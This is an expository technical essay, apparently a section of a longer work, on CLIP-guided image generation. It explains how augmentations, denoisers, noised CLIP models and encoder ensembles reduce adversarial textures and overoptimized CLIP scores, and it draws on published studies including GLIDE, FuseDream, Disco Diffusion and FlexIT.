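Weak alterations may do almost nothing to counter an adversarial attack. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, attacked CLIP on 16 sets of photographs by changing each pixel value by at most 1/255. CLIP's average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 2.7%. Adding random noise of up to 4/255 raised it only to 3.9%, while combining nine views of each image (four crops, their mirror images and a mirrored copy of the whole) raised it to 33.3%. Against a stronger attack of 4/255, the nine views restored only 7.8% accuracy, and noise restored none.

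To find out why noise failed, Xing and colleagues measured how far it moved an image's vector. Under weak noise, the vectors of attacked images moved less than those of untouched photographs, which they call "false stability". Under strong noise, the vectors of attacked images moved disproportionately far. It therefore takes a heavy disturbance to dislodge an adversarial image for CLIP.

In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found the same reversal with two kinds of noise and with geometric and color changes. Noise of up to 48/255 restored a good deal of accuracy even against the stronger attack, while accuracy on untouched photographs declined only gradually. Malik and colleagues conclude that the strength of an alteration matters more than its type. In CLIP models trained to resist attacks, the difference between attacked and untouched images largely disappeared.

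Faint noise would therefore give little protection in CLIP-guided synthesis. The noise in the widely copied VQGAN+CLIP code had an average standard deviation of about 13 brightness levels. Uniform noise with the same standard deviation extends about 22 levels in either direction, which is between the 4 levels that failed and the 48 that worked. The code's crops and tilts may have given more protection than its noise.

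Even the better figures probably overstate how well the defense works, because Xing and colleagues assumed an attacker who didn't know about the alterations to the images. An optimizer guided by CLIP receives the gradient through the alterations at every step, so it can adapt to them as Athalye and colleagues did.

### The same alterations without a generator

FuseDream always combines its alterations with BigGAN. Lee and Chang (2022), in *Understanding Pure CLIP Guidance for Voxel Grid NeRF Models*, tested the alterations on three-dimensional objects without a pretrained generator. Their simplest parameterization, the 3D equivalent of bare pixels, is a grid of small cubes, each with its own density and color. The program renders the grid from a random camera position, alters the rendering, scores it with CLIP, and adjusts the cubes.

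They switched three groups of alterations on and off and compared the results by eye:

- With none, the objects were noisy and incoherent.
- With DiffAugment alone, suitable textures appeared, but the material was scattered like a cloud of dots.
- With random backgrounds alone, the material gathered into something more like a solid object.
- With DiffAugment and random backgrounds together, the objects matched the prompts more clearly.
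- Adding changes of perspective removed stray background texture from an apple tree but made a plate of food overly smooth, almost like a cartoon.

The random backgrounds show how specific an alteration's effect can be. A pattern of thin haze depends on what is behind it, so the program disrupts it by randomly placing a checkerboard, a texture or noise there. Solid material looks the same against all of these backgrounds.

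A result from Lee and Chang seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' claim that averaging makes the score smoother and easier to maximize. When Lee and Chang used the alterations without a further term that encourages matter to form a ball, the grid stayed empty and the gradients were close to zero. They suspect that the alterations make the score more discontinuous. Another explanation, based on the averaging argument, is that the altered copies of an empty scene may have no useful change in common, so their gradients mostly cancel.

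Lee and Chang also compared the CLIP model they optimized with a held-out one. For 153 prompts, they rendered each finished object from a new angle and checked how often each model picked out the right prompt. Dream Fields, an earlier program, relied on random backgrounds.

| Method | Optimized model (ViT-B/16) | Held-out model (ViT-B/32) |
|---|---|---|
| Dream Fields | 93.5% | 59.8% |
| Grid of cubes | 90.9% | 83.0% |
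| Grid computed by a small network | 98.7% | 88.2% |

Dream Fields scores slightly higher than the plain grid with the optimized model, but 23 points lower with the held-out model. The programs differ in more than their alterations, so the table can't show what closed the gap, but it does show that little can be learned from the optimized score alone. The held-out model is also a CLIP model and probably shares some of the optimized model's weaknesses.

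The alterations worked less well with a larger model. When ViT-L/14 alone guided the synthesis, the objects were still very noisy with all three groups of alterations switched on. Lee and Chang suggest that adversarial images become easier to find as CLIP models grow.

### Two judges on COCO

Liu and colleagues measured FuseDream on 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that people have described in writing. The version they measured had two further improvements besides AugCLIP. It scores 10,000 random latent codes and keeps the best few as starting points, with k, the number kept, set to 5 or 10. It then optimizes a weighted sum of these codes,

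ξ = w₁ξ₁ + … + w_kξ_k

adjusting both the codes and the weights. The sum can't produce any picture that a single code couldn't, but changing one weight moves the search a long way at once, which helps it escape from poor solutions.

The choice of starting points was essential. When Liu and colleagues drew the class embedding from a normal distribution instead of from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the pictures were still noise at the end of the search. Li and colleagues had found that much smaller random changes to the embeddings spoiled BigGAN's pictures. AugCLIP evidently couldn't correct a search that started so far outside the generator's usual range.

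The main measure on COCO is retrieval accuracy, or R-precision, which *AttnGAN* (2017) introduced for text-to-image systems. A judging model compares a generated picture with its own caption and 99 unrelated ones, and the picture counts as a success if its own caption ranks first. Guessing would succeed 1% of the time. Liu and colleagues used two judging models, CLIP, whose score FuseDream and Big Sleep optimize, and DAMSM, the image and text networks from *AttnGAN*, which neither method uses. They also report FID, for which lower is better.

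| Images | Retrieval, judged by CLIP | Retrieval, judged by DAMSM | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.8% | 68.6% | 6.1 |
| Big Sleep | 91.9% | 28.8% | 66.5 |
| FuseDream, k = 5, 256 pixels | 96.4% | 65.6% | 21.2 |
| FuseDream, k = 10, 256 pixels | 98.5% | 66.1% | 21.9 |
| AttnGAN | 65.7% | 83.0% | 28.8 |
| DM-GAN | 65.5% | 91.9% | 27.3 |

CLIP scores Big Sleep's pictures as better matches for their captions than the photographs the captions were written to describe. A generated picture could really match better, because a photograph contains details its caption leaves out, while a program might draw only what the caption mentions. But a second model, DAMSM, should then also match the pictures to their captions, and it picks the right caption for fewer than a third of them. Much of Big Sleep's CLIP score must therefore come from something other than a likeness that both models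 can detect.

FuseDream scores only 4.5 points higher than Big Sleep when measured with CLIP, but 37 points higher with DAMSM, which puts it within three points of real photographs. Its CLIP score is still higher than that of the photographs, so some overoptimization probably remains. Increasing k from 5 to 10 added two points with CLIP and half a point with DAMSM, less than the variation between repeated measurements.

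AttnGAN and DM-GAN, two generators trained on COCO, show the reverse pattern. They score well below real photographs on CLIP but above them on DAMSM, because their training used DAMSM. *Object-driven Text-to-Image Synthesis via Adversarial Training* (2019), which supplied the evaluation code for FuseDream, describes DAMSM as both part of the training objective and an evaluation metric. Hinz, Heinrich and Wermter (2019), in *Semantic Object Accuracy for Generative Text-to-Image Synthesis*, had already noticed that some systems matched or beat real photographs on retrieval. None of those systems came close to real photographs when an object detector checked whether the pictures contained the things their captions mentioned.

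Dinh, Nguyen and Hua (2021), in *TISE*, traced the inflated retrieval scores to this double use of DAMSM and proposed CLIP as an independent measure. That works for generators trained with DAMSM, but with CLIP-guided programs the same model would again both guide the images and score them. Dinh and colleagues describe a similar case with object detectors, where CPGAN outscored real photographs on a test that used the same detector as CPGAN.

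The FID scores support the DAMSM results. Big Sleep's images are much further from real photographs than FuseDream's, with an FID of 66.5 against 21.2. Both systems use BigGAN, so the difference must come from which of BigGAN's possible images each search reaches. FuseDream's lead over AttnGAN and DM-GAN is harder to interpret because, as Hinz and colleagues point out, FID relies on a classifier trained on ImageNet, and BigGAN was trained on ImageNet too.

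DAMSM is also an imperfect measure, since it picks the wrong caption for nearly a third of real photographs. It was trained on real photographs, so it may fail on Big Sleep's dreamlike pictures partly because of their style, even when a person could tell what they show.

The table is weak evidence for AugCLIP in particular, because every FuseDream row combines the averaged score, the selected starting points and the weighted sum of codes. Big Sleep is not an example of a search without averaging either, since it already scores random crops. Liu and colleagues ran BigGAN with the plain CLIP score and found the pictures even worse than Big Sleep's, but they show this only in examples and report no COCO numbers for it.

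## CLIP-guided diffusion and GLIDE: a denoiser as prior and a scorer trained on noise

CLIP-guided diffusion turns noise into a picture in many small steps, using CLIP's gradient to steer each step toward the prompt. Its generator prior is a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise from photographs, which pulls the picture back toward photographs after each CLIP adjustment. Katherine Crowson released notebooks for the method in 2021. GLIDE, which OpenAI published that December, replaced the ordinary CLIP with one trained on noisy images, but OpenAI's raters preferred pictures guided without any CLIP model.

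### Diffusion sampling

A diffusion model learns from photographs with noise added to them. At step t the noisy image is

x_t = a_t x₀ + σ_t ε

where x₀ is the photograph, ε is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and a_t² + σ_t² = 1. When σ_t is close to 1 the image is almost pure noise, and when it is close to 0 the image is almost clean. The denoiser receives x_t and t and learns to predict the noise. Its prediction, ε̂, also gives an estimate of the clean image:

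x̂₀ = (x_t − σ_t ε̂) / a_t

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, estimates the clean image, and mixes that estimate with slightly less noise than before. It repeats this until no noise is left.

The denoiser is trained to minimize the average squared error, so its best estimate is the average of all the clean images that could lie under the noise. At first, almost any photograph could be under the noise, so the estimate is a blur. As the noise falls, fewer images remain possible and details appear.

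### Crowson's guidance step

According to nerdyrodent's *CLIP-Guided-Diffusion*, Crowson's 256-pixel notebook used a denoiser that OpenAI had trained on ImageNet without class labels. The 512-pixel notebook used a larger OpenAI model, fine-tuned to work without labels. Neither denoiser received a caption, so the prompt affected the picture only through CLIP.

OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmagic.models.editors.disco_diffusion.guider* has a readable version of the guidance step. It implements Disco Diffusion, a notebook derived from Crowson's. At each noise level, the code does the following.

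1. **Predict.** The denoiser estimates the clean image, x̂₀.
2. **Blend.** The program mixes the estimate with the noisy image: x_in = σ_t x̂₀ + (1 − σ_t) x_t.
3. **Cut.** It takes random crops of the blend, as Big Sleep did, and alters them further.
4. **Score.** An ordinary CLIP model compares the crops with the prompt, using the same spherical distance as VQGAN+CLIP.
5. **Penalize.** The program adds penalties for roughness and for colors outside the permitted range.
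6. **Send the gradient back.** It computes how the total would change with each value of x_t, going back through CLIP, the blend and the denoiser.
7. **Limit.** If the root mean square of the gradient exceeds 0.05, the program scales the whole gradient down to that size.

The sampler then shifts the average of the next, slightly cleaner image by the gradient times the variance of the noise in that step.

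The blend keeps most of the noise away from CLIP. Early in sampling, σ_t is close to 1 and the blend is nearly all estimate. Later it contains "increasingly more of the noisy" image, as Weights & Biases' *CLIP Guided Diffusion* puts it, but by then that image is nearly clean. The noise from x_t has a standard deviation of (1 − σ_t)σ_t in the blend, which is never more than 0.25, or about 32 of 255 brightness levels when pixel values run from −1 to 1. CLIP still scores blurry images at the start of sampling and grainy ones in the middle.

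The roughness penalty, tv_scale (tv stands for total variation), grows with the differences between neighboring pixels. It is one of the high-frequency penalties used in feature visualization.

The range penalty, range_scale, applies to the estimated clean image, whose values should lie between −1 and 1. A value inside that range costs nothing, and one outside it costs the square of the overshoot. The programmer afiaka87, who packaged Crowson's method as a command-line program, gives these settings:

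| Setting | What it controls | Usual value |
|---|---|---|
| clip_guidance_scale | Weight on the distance from the prompt | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| tv_scale | Weight on roughness | 0 to 200 |
| range_scale | Weight on out-of-range color | 50 |
| num_cutouts | Crops per step | 16 |
| timestep_respacing | Number of steps | 1,000 |

With these weights, the range penalty mainly stops colors from going far out of range and does little about small overshoots. If every value in the picture is 0.2 outside the permitted range, the penalty adds 50 × 0.2² = 2 to the total. Raising the CLIP score from 0.15 to 0.30 reduces the spherical distance by 0.21, which at a scale of 1,000 takes 210 off the total. An overshoot has to reach about 2, the full width of the permitted range, before its penalty is comparable.

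The settings don't transfer between denoisers. For OpenAI's 64-pixel model, which uses a different noise schedule, afiaka87 recommends starting with a guidance scale of 5 and a tv_scale of 0.00001, but says the reason is unclear.

Guidance that is too strong lowers the quality of the picture. Crowson later rewrote the program. *CLIP Guided Diffusion, version 2*, written under the name crowsonkb, explains that the new program takes smaller steps whenever guidance would disturb a step by more than a set limit, again 0.05 by default. Lowering this limit improves the picture, and the limit matters most at the start, when guidance disturbs the steps most. Weights & Biases calls using fewer than 250 steps "risky", presumably because each push from the guidance is then larger and the denoiser has fewer chances to correct it.

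### How the denoiser corrects a push

A denoiser simple enough to write out in full shows what the correction consists of. Qiu, Kutulakos and Lindell (2026), in *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models*, use one that needs no neural network. For a finite collection of clean images y₁, y₂ and so on, the best estimate is their weighted average, and the weight of y_i is

w_i = exp(−‖x_t − a_t y_i‖² / 2σ_t²)

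An image counts for more the closer its scaled-down version lies to x_t.

Now suppose that CLIP's gradient adds a pattern δ to x_t. Working through the exponent, the ratio between the weights of any two images y₁ and y₂ is multiplied by

exp(a_t δ · (y₁ − y₂) / σ_t²)

If δ is at right angles to the difference between every pair of images in the collection, this factor is always 1 and the estimate doesn't change. An adversarial grain that appears in no photograph comes close to this case. If δ instead points from pictures of dogs toward pictures of cats, the cats gain weight and the estimate moves toward them. The denoiser therefore passes on only the part of the push that distinguishes one real picture from another.

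The discarded part disappears gradually. The simplest sampler treats whatever is missing from the estimate as noise and shrinks it along with the real noise, by a factor of σ_{t−1}/σ_t at each step. A pattern that enters when σ is 0.5 is a tenth of its original size when σ reaches 0.05, and is gone by the end. Samplers that replace some of the old noise with fresh noise at each step remove the pattern sooner.

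A fixed decoder doesn't correct the image this way. VQGAN limits the search to pictures it can decode, but if a bad picture is among them, the optimizer can move toward it over hundreds of passes with nothing to push it back. Guided diffusion can change all 196,608 values of a 256×256 picture, so no image is strictly out of reach, but later denoising steps can undo each change. The guidance also weakens as the noise falls, because the sampler multiplies it by the variance of the noise in that step. The last steps settle the fine detail, so that detail comes mostly from the denoiser.

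A real denoiser only approximates this ideal one, and its corrections favor whatever it learned from. Crowson's learned from ImageNet, like BigGAN.

### How CLIP can override the denoiser

The blend gives CLIP a way around the denoiser. Let g be the gradient with respect to the blended image, and J the matrix that records how the estimate x̂₀ changes with x_t. The gradient with respect to x_t is then

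(1 − σ_t) g + σ_t Jᵀ g

The second term passes through the denoiser, much as BigGAN's gradient passed through the generator. But the first term is the raw pixel gradient, which easily produces adversarial grain, and its share grows as the noise falls. The shrinking variance keeps this term small only if the guidance scale is moderate. Very strong guidance also produces images that no longer look like photographs with random noise added, the only kind of input the denoiser was trained on.

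In *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) recorded a case of this with an image classifier in place of CLIP. They guided an ImageNet diffusion model toward the class "indigo bird" with a ResNet-50 trained only on clean images. The classifier's error fluctuated in the early steps and then fell quickly, reaching a low level even in a run that failed to produce the bird. The denoiser was active at every step but didn't prevent this.

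They then took the denoiser away and followed the gradients alone for 1,000 steps from a random background. The ResNet-50 produced nothing recognizable for "cock" or "goldfinch". A classifier trained on noisy images produced pictures that resembled the birds. Shen and colleagues explain the difference with a limit like the one from randomized smoothing. If a loss never exceeds C in size, its average over noisy copies of the image, with noise of standard deviation σ, can't have a slope steeper than

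C √(2 / (πσ²)) ≈ 0.8 C / σ

The limit is of little use at low noise. It rises from 0.8C at σ = 1 to 80C at σ = 0.01, so the protection should fade just as the fine detail appears. In addition, a classifier trained on noisy images only approximates the average in the theorem.

For use with an ordinary classifier, Shen and colleagues recommend applying random alterations to the estimated clean image and averaging the gradient over the altered copies. They considered using random noise alone, but judged that it would take an impractical number of copies. Crowson's notebooks used much the same method by 2021, with crops as the main alteration.

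### GLIDE's CLIP for noisy images

In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues write that getting recognizable pictures from the public CLIP models usually requires a set of engineered augmentations and extra penalties. They hypothesize that CLIP guides poorly because it was not trained to recognize the noisy or blurry images that come up during sampling.

So they trained what they call a noised CLIP. Its image network, f(x_t, t), receives a noisy image along with the step t, and otherwise learns to match images to captions as the original did. The noise followed the same schedule as in their diffusion model. No blend is necessary, because CLIP can score x_t directly. If μ is the average of the next image before guidance and Σ its variance, the guided average is

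μ + s Σ ∇(f(x_t, t) · g(c))

where g(c) is the vector for the caption c, the gradient is with respect to x_t, and s is the guidance scale.

To test the hypothesis, Nichol and colleagues compared Crowson's program with a simpler one of their own. They trained a noised ViT-B on the data OpenAI had used for the original CLIP, and used it to guide a 64-pixel ImageNet diffusion model at a fixed scale of 15. The diffusion model expected a class label, so they gave it a different random one at every step. A second diffusion model then enlarged the result to 256 pixels. They used no crops or extra penalties, and judged the pictures at least as good as those from Crowson's program.

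The comparison shows that guidance with a noised CLIP can work without crops and penalties. It is weaker evidence for the explanation, because a fair test would have swapped only the CLIP model, and these programs differed in other ways. A 64-pixel picture has 12,288 values, a sixteenth as many as Crowson's program could adjust, which leaves much less room for an adversarial pattern. The enlarging step then adds fine detail that CLIP never influenced. In GLIDE, where this step comes from, it also receives the caption, so it may have improved the match to the prompt. Even if the noise training was responsible, the benefit could come from the smoother score that Shen and colleagues describe rather than from familiarity with noisy images.

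Training a classifier on noisy images doesn't entirely remove adversarial noise from its gradients. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) still finds it in the gradients of an ImageNet classifier trained this way. When the same kind of classifier was trained on noisy images that an adversarial attack had also altered, its gradients contained much less of this noise, and the images it guided fit their class better.

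### CLIP guidance against classifier-free guidance

GLIDE's main model receives the caption directly, so guidance only strengthens an influence that the caption already has. Classifier-free guidance does this without a scorer. During a final stage of training, Nichol and colleagues replaced 20% of the captions with an empty text, so that the denoiser could also work without one. At each sampling step the program asks for both predictions and extrapolates:

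ε̂ = ε(x_t | ∅) + s (ε(x_t | c) − ε(x_t | ∅))

Here ∅ is the empty caption and s is again a guidance scale. If the predicted noise at some pixel is 0.5 without the caption and 0.6 with it, a scale of 3 gives 0.8. The program never follows the gradient of a separate network, so it can't produce adversarial textures by raising that network's score.

Nichol and colleagues compared classifier-free guidance with guidance by a noised ViT-L, the larger of their CLIP models, on COCO captions, varying the scale of each. Classifier-free guidance nearly always did better on FID and Inception Score together. But when they plotted FID against CLIP score, CLIP guidance did better and raised the CLIP score much more. They suspected that CLIP guidance was "finding adversarial examples for the evaluation CLIP model" rather than matching captions better.

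A noised ViT-L guided the pictures, and the public ViT-B/16 evaluated them. If the GLIDE paper's explanation is right, patterns that exploited one CLIP model also raised the other's score, even though the two differed in size, input resolution and exposure to noise. Half of the noised model's main training data came from the public model's training dataset, which may be why they shared weaknesses.

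Nichol and colleagues used human raters to compare CLIP guidance with classifier-free guidance. The raters saw pairs of pictures and chose the more realistic one or the one that fit the caption better. The team first used raters to find the best scale for each method (2 for CLIP guidance, 3 for classifier-free), then collected 1,000 comparisons for each question. They reported the results as Elo scores, as used in chess, where only the differences between scores matter.

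| Guidance | Realism | Match to caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| CLIP | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free | 82.7 | 110.9 |

By the usual Elo formula, a rater would prefer a picture made with classifier-free guidance to a CLIP-guided one about 71% of the time for realism and 62% for the match to the caption. The two methods ranked in the opposite order by CLIP score.

Raters would favor CLIP guidance over no guidance about 69% of the time for matching the caption, but only 52% of the time for realism. Part of the rise in CLIP score therefore reflected a better match that people could see. The rest need not be adversarial texture in the strict sense, because CLIP also gives higher scores to images with repeated subjects or written words, which raters can see and may dislike. Nichol and colleagues didn't examine the pictures for either, so their explanation of the gap remains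 a likely hypothesis.

### The opposite result with the released models

In Crowson and colleagues' small human study of VQGAN+CLIP, the GLIDE model that OpenAI released scored higher with CLIP guidance than with classifier-free guidance on ten of the twelve prompts and tied on the other two.

The released model's small size probably doesn't fully explain the reversal. Nichol and colleagues trained another model of the same size on their full data, and classifier-free guidance raised its Elo score for matching captions from −136 to 71. The question raters were asked can't explain the reversal either, because OpenAI's raters also preferred classifier-free guidance when judging how well images matched their captions.

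The training data is a better candidate. OpenAI filtered images of people, violent images and some hate symbols out of the released denoiser's data, and the model also became worse at harmless things such as an orange triangle or a recycling symbol. Nichol and colleagues attribute this to the smaller dataset. The released noised CLIP was trained on the same images plus a filtered version of the original CLIP data, so its training data probably covered more of what a prompt might mention. Classifier-free guidance can only amplify the difference that a caption makes to the denoiser's own prediction. If the denoiser has barely learned a subject, that difference contains little useful information to amplify, and a CLIP model that recognizes the subject can help.

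An experiment from OpenAI's safety testing supports this. Nichol and colleagues found no prompt that made the released denoiser produce a recognizable human on its own. When they combined it with a public CLIP model trained on unfiltered images, using Crowson's program, the prompt "a happy person" produced objects somewhat like faces. CLIP had pushed the denoiser beyond what it could draw from the caption alone. Adversarial patterns get through because CLIP can override the prior in this way.

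The prompts also differed, and the study is too small to be strong evidence about which method is better in general. But it suggests that CLIP guidance helps more when the denoiser has learned less.

### Guiding a denoiser made from one picture

In June 2026 Qiu and colleagues used CLIP to guide a denoiser whose only image data is a single picture. The denoiser is the weighted average described above, taken over small overlapping patches of that picture. To restyle the picture with a prompt such as "Van Gogh" or "Cubism", they first run the sampler backward, which turns the picture into a noisy image that keeps its layout. They then remove the noise under the guidance of CLIP ViT-B/32.

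The program still augments the picture before CLIP scores it, taking crops of 85% and 95% of its size, rescaling and mirroring it, and varying its brightness and color. It also rewrites the prompt in more than a dozen ways, including "a photo of" and "high quality image of", and averages the cosine distances.

The rewritten prompts probably offer little protection against adversarial textures. If û is the image vector and v₁ to v_M are the text vectors, all of length 1, the average cosine is

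(û · v₁ + … + û · v_M) / M = û · v̄

where v̄ is the average text vector. Scoring against all the phrasings is thus the same as scoring against one slightly different target. A pattern that fools CLIP has only that single target to match, whereas each alteration of the image changes the pattern itself.

Qiu and colleagues had the opposite problem from the one Shen and colleagues describe. Their denoiser tended to undo CLIP's changes, understandably, since it learned only from patches of the unstyled picture. They therefore keep 90% of the previous guided image at each step and take only 10% from the new estimate. Even if the new estimates contain no trace of a change, about 35% of it remains after ten steps. This would preserve an unwanted pattern just as well as a brushstroke. To counter this, they reduce the guidance strength to zero by the last step, and can restrict each update to the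 pixels where CLIP's gradient is largest.

They also tried running the sampler backward to five different noise levels, from σ = 0.1 to pure noise, with the prompt "Cubism". Starting from more noise reduced what they call "CLIP-induced noise" in the picture, but also made it resemble the original slightly less. They kept the change in noise per step constant, so a run from pure noise had 200 denoising steps and one from σ = 0.1 had about 20. The cleaner result would be expected if the denoiser removes adversarial patterns gradually, and it came even though CLIP steered the image ten times as often in the longer run. But the evidence is one picture and one prompt, judged by eye, and the runs differed in both the number of steps and the amount of noise at the start.

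## Disco Diffusion: averaging several CLIP models

Disco Diffusion was a notebook for CLIP-guided diffusion that scored every picture with three CLIP models, in the hope that a pattern that fooled one would barely raise the scores from the other two. A programmer known as Somnai released the first version in October 2021, building on Katherine Crowson's notebook and denoisers. Disco Diffusion also changed its crops during a run, so that CLIP scored mostly the whole picture early on and mostly close-ups later.

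### A notebook with many authors

The README of *Disco Diffusion* (2021) credits several people with parts of the program. Daniel Russell adapted Crowson's notebook to run in 15 to 100 steps instead of 1,000 and strengthened its augmentations. Dango233 and nshepperd further improved the short runs. Vark wrote the code for loading several CLIP models. According to the README, using several models "may greatly improve accuracy". Somnai then packaged the result, and Adam Letts and others extended it during 2022.

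htoyryla (2022), in *Basic disco diffusion with masks, command line only*, reproduces version 5.4 with some additions. Its settings offer nine of OpenAI's CLIP models, of which three are on by default: ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and RN50. An older list of defaults in the same file has the larger RN50x4 in place of RN50.

Crowson's later rewrite accepts several CLIP models but uses only ViT-B/16 by default, with 32 crops per step.

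### The combined loss and what it costs

For each encoder m, the program takes N views of the picture x and averages their distances from the prompt t:

D_m(x) = (1/N) [d(f_m(A_m1(x)), g_m(t)) + … + d(f_m(A_mN(x)), g_m(t))]

Here f_m and g_m are the encoder's image and text networks, A_m1 to A_mN are the random crops and alterations, and d is the spherical distance that VQGAN+CLIP used. With M encoders, the total is

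L(x) = w₁D₁(x) + … + w_M D_M(x)

In Disco Diffusion every weight w equals the guidance scale. Each encoder gets its own random crops.

Equal weights don't give the encoders equal influence. The image moves along the sum of their gradients, and an encoder whose score changes more steeply contributes a longer gradient. If three gradients are at right angles and one is three times as long as each of the others, it accounts for 9/11, or 82%, of the squared length of the sum. An encoder that is unusually easy to fool may have steep gradients, in which case it would dominate the ensemble even though averaging was meant to limit its influence.

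The program also adds the distances without dividing by the number of encoders, so using more encoders strengthens the guidance unless the program's cap on gradient size already limits it. A picture made with one encoder may therefore differ from a picture made with three partly because the guidance strength differs.

By default the program scores 16 views per encoder in each of four batches, so three encoders score 192 views per step. In a log from one copy of *Disco Diffusion*, a default run took 240 steps at 1.33 seconds each, or a little over five minutes. To save time, the program uses a small second denoiser to estimate the clean picture that CLIP scores, so the gradient doesn't have to pass back through the large one.

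According to the settings, additional encoders come at "a hefty VRAM cost" (memory on the graphics card). The three default image encoders have about 212 million weights in total, which take up only about 0.4 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The intermediate results needed for backpropagation take up far more. Disco Diffusion limits this by computing the gradient for one encoder and one batch at a time, so peak memory use depends mainly on the encoder that needs the most memory, while the running time grows with every encoder added.

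### What a second encoder can remove that more views cannot

Random views weaken a pattern that depends on its exact position or scale, but they don't help when an encoder wrongly associates a feature, such as a color or texture, with the prompt wherever it appears. A second encoder may not share that error, while an actual lighthouse should raise the score from both.

The calculation for FuseDream's altered copies also applies to encoders. Suppose that each encoder's gradient, after averaging over views, is the sum of two parts at right angles. One part has length 1, points toward drawing the subject, and is the same for all encoders. The other has length 2 and points toward that encoder's own flaws. The table gives the subject's share of the squared length of the step.

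In the right-hand column, half of the flawed part's squared length comes from a component that all the encoders share, and averaging can't reduce that component.

| Encoders | Subject's share, unrelated flaws | Subject's share, half the flaws in common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 43% | 27% |
| 5 | 56% | 29% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 33% |

Adversarial images often transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one network also fools another. People who attack classifiers optimize against several networks at once to make images that fool one they can't access. How much an ensemble helps therefore depends more on how different its members are than on how many there are.

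Two results described earlier suggest that adversarial patterns transfer more easily between models that share training data. Patterns from GLIDE's noised CLIP may have fooled the public ViT-B/16, which was trained on much of the same data, while Lao Beyer and colleagues' attack on CLIP barely affected the separately trained SigLIP. The experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the data.

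### Mixing architectures, then training data

Disco Diffusion uses three encoders by default, one convolutional network and two vision transformers. The convolutional network, RN50, slides small filters across the picture and combines their outputs over gradually larger areas. The transformers divide a 224-pixel picture into square patches and compare patches across the whole picture from the first layer on. ViT-B/32 uses 49 patches, each 32 pixels wide, and ViT-B/16 uses 196 patches, each 16 pixels wide. There is no particular reason for a texture tuned to a transformer's patch grid to suit a convolutional filter. It is more likely to suit the other transformer, because every boundary in the 32-pixel grid is also a boundary in the 16-pixel grid.

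But OpenAI trained all three on the same 400 million captioned images, so they could have learned the same false associations. Encoders trained by other groups offered a way around this. In December 2021, Disco Diffusion added SLIP models, which combine CLIP's training task with learning from images alone, but removed them within weeks because of software conflicts. In July 2022 it added OpenCLIP, a family of independently trained CLIP models, most of them trained on the public LAION datasets.

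*Majesty Diffusion*, by Dango233 and apolinario, guides a diffusion model that also receives the caption. Its default encoders are OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 and an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B. This ensemble mixes training data and patch sizes but no longer mixes architectures, since all three encoders are transformers.

Users could also turn on CLOOB, a model related to CLIP but with a different training objective, which was off by default. Crowson had trained the available version on LAION-400M. The active code weights all encoders equally. Dango233 and apolinario evidently considered unequal weights, since a disabled fragment of the code would have given CLOOB a weight of 0.4 and doubled the weights of the LAION-2B encoder and two large OpenAI encoders.

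The notebook also adds up the distances from all the encoders before it computes a gradient, so it has to hold the intermediate results of every encoder at once. To save memory, it can discard some of these results and recompute them when needed.

### FlexIT's measurements

The evidence for using ensembles in Disco Diffusion comes almost entirely from users' side-by-side comparisons of pictures. Ethan Smith credits "the experiments and findings" of other users for his guide to the notebook. Such comparisons can show how a setting affects a picture's style, but they are poor evidence about adversarial textures because the people judging knew the prompts and each picture also depends on its random start.

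Better evidence comes from a program that edits photographs. Couairon, Grechka and colleagues (2022), in *FlexIT*, changed the subject of a photograph, for instance from a cat to a tiger, by searching VQGAN's latent codes for 160 steps, starting from the photograph's own code. For each encoder the target vector p is the text vector of the new subject, plus 0.2 times the photograph's vector, minus 0.4 times the text vector of the old subject. FlexIT joins the vectors from its encoders end to end and minimizes the squared distance to the joined targets. For three encoders this is

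‖(u₁, u₂, u₃) − (p₁, p₂, p₃)‖² = ‖u₁ − p₁‖² + ‖u₂ − p₂‖² + ‖u₃ − p₃‖²

where u₁ to u₃ are the picture's vectors. Joining vectors is thus another way of adding up the losses with equal weights. Penalties on changes to the picture and to its latent code keep the result close to the original.

Couairon and colleagues evaluated the edits with DeiT, an image classifier trained on ImageNet that played no part in the search. An edit succeeded if DeiT ranked the new subject first among 273 classes. They varied the number of encoders and the number of randomly flipped, rotated and cropped copies that each encoder scored per step.

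| Encoders | Unaltered picture | 1 altered copy | 8 altered copies | Seconds per edit, 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 alone | 9.4% | 37.5% | 35.1% | 33 |
| RN50x4 alone | 13.4% | 32.5% | 31.0% | 53 |
| Both | 23.0% | 50.6% | 47.8% | 64 |
| Both and RN50 | 30.4% | 54.9% | 52.6% | 75 |
| Those three, ViT-B/16 and RN50x16 | 39.6% | 60.3% | 60.1% | 176 |

Adding a second encoder raised the success rate by at least 12 percentage points with eight copies. A third added about 5 points, and a fourth and fifth together added 7.5 points while more than doubling the time.

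Adding encoders seems to have made the edits better, not just larger. The sum of distances grows with each encoder, so more encoders could have succeeded simply by outweighing the penalties. But as encoders were added, the edited pictures stayed slightly closer to the originals, by a measure of visual similarity that the search had not used. They also came closer to real photographs of the new subject. With eight copies, the distance on a variant of FID fell from about 77 with either encoder alone to 56 with three and 52 with five.

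Augmentation and ensembles each helped on their own and worked best together. Five encoders scoring the unaltered picture did about as well as a single ViT-B/32 scoring one altered copy. One altered copy per step gave at least as many successes as eight. Increasing the number from eight to 32 did not improve the success rate with three encoders and lowered it with five. This is further evidence against the idea that augmentation helps mainly by steadying the gradient.

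Couairon and colleagues chose encoders with different architectures because they expected "complementary inductive biases". The table can't confirm this, because the pair combines a convolutional network with a transformer and there is no pair from a single family to compare it with. The effect of mixing training data is also untested, since OpenAI trained all five encoders.

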